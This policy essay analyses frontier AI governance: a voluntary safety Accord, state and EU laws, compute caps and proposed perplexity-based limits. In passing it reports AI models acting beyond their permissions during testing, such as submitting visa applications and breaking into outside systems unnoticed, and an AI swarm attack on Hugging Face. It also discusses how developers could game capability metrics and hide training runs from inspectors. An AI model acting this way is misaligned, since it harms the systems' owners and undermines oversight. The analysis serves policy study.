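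This reading is slightly harsh, since the companies also write in the closing lines that they "are committed to doing this". But the broader criticism holds, because a CFIUS agreement must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and the Accord's text secures none of these. The essay also describes the Accord as less detailed than the 2023 White House commitments, on which companies scored on average just over half the available marks in Wang and colleagues' study.

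Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* collects other objections. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said that the Accord lets companies define safety on their own terms. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that it leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and proposes no way to measure them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, pointed out that it doesn't mention slowing down, although Amodei, one of its signatories, had called for that only two weeks earlier. Amodei had also written that regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective way to slow down.

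Supporters value the Accord's flexibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but lists questions it leaves unanswered. National Law Review adds that a rulebook prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. The four layers should age well because a company can audit its controls whatever its models can do, and because the layers specify very little about how good those controls must be.

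Londoño also argues that the Accord could have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish companies for breaking public promises. The FTC has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It could easily show this if a company advertised an independent audit it never commissioned. The case would be much harder against a company that said it "should" have an auditor and then was slow to hire one, because the company could point to the vagueness that the former CFIUS negotiator complained about.

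### The December deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, which prompted the task force's first "action" (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Stan reported the warning on 16 October in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), so the 120 days should run out around February 2027.

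On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates, which CNA listed from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
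| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The meeting does add heft, because the September text had no dates, whereas the Seoul deadline had made it easy to see who missed it.

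The Accord gave the six companies 93 days from signing to hire an auditor and 124 days to agree on minimum standards. The Paris Agreement's first global stocktake, by contrast, came eight years after the agreement was adopted. The Accord's faster timetable suits a field in which developers release new models every few weeks.

But the Paris Agreement works in cycles, whereas each of the Accord's deadlines falls only once, with no second audit or board review scheduled. The reviewers are also less independent than those under Paris, because each company picks its own auditor and its own directors review whether it has complied. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but there the law sets the accounting rules and makes the results public. Finally, nobody could combine six private judgements that controls are "operating as intended" into a stocktake.

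### State laws that hold companies to their own words

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord. It applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above a set amount of compute. Each must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework.

Under SB 53, a framework must cover, among other subjects, the thresholds the company uses to identify catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased model weights, who makes decisions inside the company, and the risks from using a model internally before release. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as, broadly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The company sets the thresholds and decides what to do when a model reaches them.

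Once a large developer has written its framework, it faces a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" or makes a materially misleading statement about how it follows the framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents.

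New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the text close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

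### The EU's duty to reduce risk

The European Union's AI Act works differently because the law itself requires companies to reduce risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it write their own safety framework, send it to the Commission's AI Office, and promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under that framework.

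OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but must show in some other way that it complies. This deals with holdouts better than the Paris Agreement does, since a country that declines to join that agreement has no duties under it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
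| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | The same | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, through the code or another adequate method |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | External evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
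| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

Like the Paris Agreement, the state laws make the procedure binding and leave the content to each party. They go further, because a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, unlike a country that misses its climate target. Legislators have in effect made company-written pledges enforceable without having to agree on what the pledges should contain.

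The fines under California's SB 53 are too small to make any developer postpone a major model. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.005 percent of a year's sales for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. The European maximum for the same company is $600 million. If SB 53 changes behaviour, it will probably do so by exposing companies to an investigation, embarrassing documents and awkward questions from investors.

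### Rewriting the rule first

A company can avoid breaking its framework by changing it. Suppose a developer has promised to stop training any model that reaches a certain threshold, and a model is about to reach it. Continuing to train past the threshold would violate SB 53, but the developer can delete the promise first and then has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. It doesn't need permission, and the new framework can be less strict than the old one. An attorney general could argue that the published version still applies until the company replaces it, but that would delay the change by a month at most.

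SB 53 sets some limits on how a company can weaken its framework. The new version must still cover every subject on the statutory list, and the justification must not be misleading. The company must also make the change publicly, so critics can compare the two versions. New York's amended law follows California's closely on this point. Neither law includes an expectation like the Paris Agreement's that each new plan will go beyond the last, though that expectation has proved weak. SB 53 allows changes like Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which the company published with its reasons.

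The EU puts firmer limits on companies rewriting their frameworks. A signatory to the code must send the AI Office its updated framework within days, with a changelog explaining what it changed and why. More importantly, the company's duty under the AI Act to mitigate systemic risks stays the same when it edits its framework. If the Commission thinks a weaker framework leaves too much risk, it can demand further measures, fine the company or, in serious cases, restrict the model or take it off the European market. Whether the Commission would do this to an American company depends as much on politics as on law.

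Laws like California's also give companies a reason to promise less. A prosecutor can prove that a company broke a precise promise, so its lawyers will prefer phrases like the "may consider" that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks before these laws took effect. Barrett saw the same danger in climate treaties. Companies can also keep their bolder promises in a separate document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Whether California could enforce the voluntary policy is debatable, although the ban on misleading statements would cover some of what Anthropic claims about it.

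The Accord and SB 53 could make up for each other's main weakness, since the Accord has no penalties and SB 53 has no auditors. If a signatory wrote its promise of an annual outside audit into its Californian framework, the attorney general could enforce that promise with SB 53's penalties, but companies are not obliged to include it.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. Fortune reported that The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, accused the company of breaking its own framework by leaving out safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when a model had both strong hacking skills and the ability to work independently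 for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a text against the company that wrote it. OpenAI had the best claim to know what the sentence meant, and it could clarify it afterwards. A court might well read an ambiguous promise against the company, but someone would have to bring the case. On the day of the Accord, according to Nautilus, a Californian legal non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties.

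Regulators also depend on companies to report their own incidents. PYMNTS reports that some organizations never noticed when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into their systems during testing. If the victim doesn't know and the developer stays silent, the reporting deadlines in these laws have no effect. Whistleblowers are the main remedy, and SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

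The other laws have less of a record. New York's law doesn't apply until January 2027, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026. European financial supervisors have moved faster with the businesses they already regulate. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, but it cannot require the same of the companies whose models might carry out those attacks.

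The state laws may also not survive in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants to replace them with a single national standard. A federal law built on the Accord's four layers could improve on SB 53 by requiring audits. But if it also overrode the state laws without requiring companies to follow their own frameworks, it would remove the only legal duty that makes those frameworks binding.

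## Limits on training compute

No government is known to have enacted a compute cap, which would forbid training runs above a set size. The laws that hold companies to their own safety frameworks instead use compute thresholds, which a developer may exceed by any amount as long as it then does what the law requires. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 applies from 10²⁶ FLOP.

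Most of the recent proposals for new laws also set compute thresholds without capping training compute. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require a qualified third party to test every model above a certain amount of compute and would let governments block a model's release if the results are bad, but it would not restrict the training run itself.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that the 10²⁶ threshold is meant to rise over time so that only a few of the largest models attract scrutiny. A cap meant to hold AI capability steady, by contrast, has to fall as algorithms improve.

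### Counting operations

To estimate the compute of a planned training run, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed it expects to achieve, and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in twelve days, and 10,000 would take nearly four months.

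Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limiting training compute as a proxy for capability. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

Compute is also the part of AI development that inspectors could most easily count, much as they count missiles, because it depends on scarce and bulky equipment. Belfield finds that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the trade in nuclear goods. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each dual-use item on the nuclear export-control list, whereas only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. He expects that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies.

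Missile limits are an imperfect comparison because inspectors can return to a silo each year and recount the warheads. A finished training run leaves behind a file of weights, which doesn't reveal how many operations produced it, so inspectors have to watch the run as it happens or reconstruct it from records.

Limits on training compute also need a rule for counting operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train with lower-precision numbers, which would leave the count open to dispute. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the actual number of operations and the 16-bit equivalent, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

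### The proposed caps

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that four specified compute limits. One of these, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to stop training runs above a critical size. The others are a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence; *A Narrow Path*, a plan led by Andrea Miotti; and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table also includes Miotti's earlier treaty, from 2023.

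| Proposal | Cap on a training run | Oversight begins at | Cap on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None |
| *Toward a Global Regime*, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| MIRI, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² FLOP | None |

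The caps differ by a factor of a thousand. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Belfield. Miotti's first cap was about a twentieth of that, though GPT-4 was already on sale when he proposed it. His treaty would ban companies and armies from developing, possessing or using models above the cap, so read literally, it would have taken GPT-4 off the market. The 2025 plans with a cap of 10²⁷ would allow about 50 times GPT-4's training compute.

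Miotti's treaty has few enforcement provisions. Countries would disclose where they keep large concentrations of chips, rehearse plans for stopping a dangerous training run, and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. They would negotiate inspection rules and an enforcement agency later. They would also review the cap in Geneva at least once a year, and Miotti expects them to lower it. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, suggests that the United States and Britain first cap training at home and then seek the rule's adoption abroad.

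Under MIRI's draft agreement, a developer that wants to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The agreement's technical body could grant exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above the 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

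Aguirre's second limit is on processing speed, which matters both during training and when a model is running. The limit is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A system running at that rate would take 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. The enforcement measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list from his proposal include kill-switches, licences and chip tracking, but no way to find hidden chips.

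*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty instead of a fixed cap on training compute. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Such a treaty would not ban a large but harmless model, but it relies on tests that are still immature. The paper cites Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Anthropic gave a similar ambiguity as a reason for rewriting its own policy in 2026.

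### How fast a cap would have to fall

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, a run of C operations after t years has an effective compute of

E = C × gᵗ

To hold E fixed, the cap therefore has to fall to E ÷ gᵗ. The table shows this cap for E = 10²⁶ FLOP, along with the number of H100s that could reach it in 100 days, running 8-bit arithmetic at half speed.

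| Years since the start | Cap if algorithms improve 3× a year | H100s needed | Cap if they improve 6× a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,700 | 10²⁶ | 11,700 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 330 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 430 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 54 |

If nobody lowered the cap, developers could comply with it and still reach effective training compute of 9 × 10²⁶ after two years at the slower rate, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ at the faster one. SALT I failed in the same way, because it froze the number of launchers and both sides put more warheads on them.

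Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3× a year, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho's team estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to 1.8× to 5.3× a year, so the right cap after two years could be as low as 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP or as high as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rate of 6× a year is a little above the interval, but not absurd if AI systems speed up the research. The study measured progress by how well models predict text, which leaves out most gains from later stages of training.

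Progress can also come in jumps. Ho's team estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A schedule that lowers the cap by a fixed percentage each month would not account for such a jump, at least until someone noticed it, and companies would have good reason to keep it quiet.

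With annual reviews, as in Miotti's treaty, effective compute would rise to three times the intended level before each meeting. The parties could allow for this by starting at a third of the intended level. Scholefield and colleagues report that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute governance, think regulators should revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". Even the Montreal Protocol's adjustments took eight to ten months to become binding, long enough for effective compute to double.

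MIRI's draft allows much faster changes. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower the cap immediately for 30 days. Keeping it lower would then require approval from the agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could refuse, so a government that benefited from an outdated cap could keep it in place. If the cap instead fell automatically on an agreed schedule, a government would need the other's consent to stop it falling. The parties would still have to agree on the schedule at the start, despite the uncertain evidence.

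Scher and colleagues doubt that lowering the cap could work for long. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be enough, and they don't think governments should monitor those. They therefore also propose banning research that makes AI training more efficient or AI systems more capable, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organizations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, so tracking them may be feasible. But the ban lacks the main advantage of a compute cap, which is that inspectors can count chips far more easily than ideas.

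### Other ways round a training cap

Developers can also use compute after training. Models such as OpenAI's o-series produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they do better with more computing time. A cap on training compute does not limit this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft concentrates on training and that limits on use would need more intrusive controls. Aguirre's speed limit would restrict some of this later computation, although a company could still run a system for longer or run many copies, depending on how the rule defined a system.

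Reinforcement learning on a finished model is another route. MIRI's draft covers it with the lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on any further training of models that existed before the agreement. However, it is unclear from the draft's definitions whether several smaller runs on the same model count together, and runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

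The hardest case may be distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model's own run can stay far below the cap while much of its ability comes from a run far above it. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and a cap could do the same. But a cap could do little about large models that already exist. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them, so anyone who has downloaded one can train a smaller model on its answers.

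Better training data has a similar effect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that even a compute limit below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, since data and algorithms would keep improving.

### Is compute a good enough proxy?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues report her argument that "scaling laws", the tendency of models to improve predictably with more compute, are patterns observed in past models, not laws of nature. A threshold based on them may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of the next model.

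Heim and Koessler are more favourable to compute, recommending it as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They find the alternatives harder to use because regulators can't easily quantify a model's architecture, have no standard measure of data quality, and would find the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) harder to monitor than compute.

This defence works much better for thresholds than for caps. If a harmless model exceeds a threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, whereas a cap would prevent the model from being built. Both miss dangerous models that fall below the line.

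Supporters of a cap can reply that it would slow the leading developers even if it is a crude measure of danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that training compute for frontier models grows by a factor of four to five a year. Algorithms improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 15. If a cap froze training compute and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow only threefold a year, and an increase that used to take one year would take about two years and four months. An indexed cap, which would fall as algorithms improved, would slow progress further.

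The reply is partly persuasive, but the rate of algorithmic progress may change. Developers that can't make progress by adding chips may assign more people to work on algorithms. Research on algorithms also uses chips, though, and a lower cap would limit the size of experiments.

A cap would also shrink the leaders' advantage, because a company below the cap could keep increasing its training compute up to the limit. This is one reason the leaders would probably want every serious competitor included from the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

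### Hidden and offshore training runs

A developer that secretly trained on 10,000 H100s for 100 days would use about 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 85 times MIRI's cap. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, rivals that obeyed the cap would need four years to make up the difference. The same hidden chips would take more than three years to exceed Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Cheating on the lower cap would therefore bring a larger advantage, as Downs and colleagues would predict, and require far fewer hidden chips.

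Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a site can be before outsiders stop noticing it:

- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres, and satellites can usually spot it.
- At 1,000, it uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets.
- At 100, it fits inside a 12-metre container with no noticeable outside cooling.

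A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that such a search is a weak basis for a firm limit, since intelligence agencies may do better. The result also depends on nobody trying to hide a data centre. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

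This makes an ageing cap much harder to enforce. At the start, a developer would need about 11,700 H100s to reach an effective 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and satellites could probably detect a cluster of that size. Two years later, it would need 1,300 at the slower rate of progress and 330 at the faster one. The container of 100 chips could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ in under four months. Inspectors therefore can't rely on finding buildings, and the agreement has to provide for tracking the chips themselves.

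Because so few companies can make advanced chips, limits on training compute would be easier to enforce for new chips than for existing ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

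Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but matched only 15 percent to a particular site. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster would be at most that large and probably much smaller, since a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, which is hard to hide. But a developer would need only a few hundred H100s to break a cap of 10²⁴ operations.

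A company could also train a model in a country that has not joined. To address this, Belfield proposes allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries whose rules on frontier AI meet an international standard, so that joining brings access to chips. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs in a similar way, and the method may work even better for chips because so few companies make them. Scher and colleagues would also restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement.

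The consequences of a violation found by inspectors are less clear. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Finke assumes that governments can't switch off each other's chips, in which case the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. MIRI's draft, by contrast, allows sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes, and the other members agree not to retaliate. But its surprise inspections need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence services.

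A government could also break the cap openly. Under New START, either side would have needed months or years to load most of its spare warheads, but a country with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ in twelve days. MIRI's draft gives a country accused of cheating five days to explain itself, which is fast for diplomacy but nearly half the time needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

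The drafts also differ on how quickly a country can legally leave. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months, the time the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. The longer period gives the remaining members more warning, but it could also make a government that fears an outside rival less willing to join.

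## The capability and speed limits proposed in late 2026

Proposals for compute caps had come mostly from researchers and campaigners outside the large AI companies, but in autumn 2026 the companies' own leaders began to propose limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

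Both men were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. Amodei wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm more capable than the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over the internet by infecting computers everywhere. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

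### OpenAI's log-perplexity limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If a test text has n tokens, and the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ … pₙ to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

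L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and its perplexity is eᴸ. Researchers also call L the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. For example, a model that gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 would have a log-perplexity of 0.77 and a perplexity of 2.15. A perfect predictor would score 0 and 1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

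Pachocki published OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5, on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores describe base models, meaning models after pretraining and before any later training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities he linked to them:

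| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Not yet reached by a released model | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

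The third and fourth columns assume natural logarithms, the usual choice for cross-entropy loss. With base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69.

Pachocki expects "transformative" new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This uncertainty is the best argument for limiting a general score, because a limit on log-perplexity, unlike a threshold for one listed danger, would stop a model before anyone knew what it could do.

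He warned that AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubted that safety research would keep pace. OpenAI's scores had already improved steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and partly to automation. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well on stronger models.

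### Better than counting compute?

A log-perplexity limit avoids the main weakness of a compute cap, which has to fall as algorithms improve, because more efficient pretraining improves a developer's score and so counts towards the limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, illustrated how little compute alone can reveal when he replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The 10²⁷ caps in two of the 2025 plans would not have stopped any of those models.

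Developers can also estimate the score before a large training run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI tested this by predicting GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code. Loss is a closer measure of capability than compute is, and developers already know how to forecast it.

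### Comparing companies' scores

Raw scores from different companies are not comparable, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, published on the day of the proposal, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models each give a 1,000-byte file the same overall probability. One splits the file into 250 tokens and scores 0.76. The other splits it into 325 tokens, spreads the same total loss over more tokens, and scores 0.58. The second model would appear far past the 0.68 mark, although it predicts the file no better.

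Dividing the total loss by the size of the file, rather than by the number of tokens, fixes this problem. The usual unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models in the example score 0.27. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested this unit when he published a score for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* gives that score as 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' scores can be compared directly only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's way of splitting text and had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

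Other companies don't have that data, and a model's score depends on whether it has trained on similar material. As a result, the shape of Anthropic's published curve is meaningful, but nobody can compare its height with OpenAI's (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for everyone (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). They are probably right, and a leak of the test set would matter less than it does for an ordinary benchmark, because a developer that trained on the test text would only push its own model closer to the limit.

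OpenAI's own curve may also be less consistent than it looks. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the curve doesn't correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test data is small.

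### How a company could game the score

A log-perplexity limit would give companies a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, whereas on most benchmarks they try to make them look more capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. If a Z comes up in the test, the model has given it a probability of zero, so the logarithm and the model's perplexity are infinite. Such a model could still be extremely capable.

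An auditor would notice that trick at once. It would be harder to judge a company that trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, adopted an odd way of splitting text, or added data that worsened the score in a way that is hard to reverse, because each could have an honest purpose. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and to retrain a model briefly to see whether the company has hidden some of the model's ability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan also thinks companies could worsen the score with almost no harm to the model.

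*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that, even without gaming, a lower perplexity doesn't always mean a more accurate model. Confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten, and 0.0001 the tenth time, has a log-perplexity of 1.02. A model that gives it 0.45 every time has a lower log-perplexity, 0.80, even if it picks the right token less often. This matters less when companies compare very large models over a lot of text, but it is another reason not to treat small differences as meaningful.

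### Reasoning and later training

Pachocki himself lists the most serious objection, which is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan makes this his main argument. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it doesn't change the base model's loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with a capability score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks, adapting the Epoch Capabilities Index:

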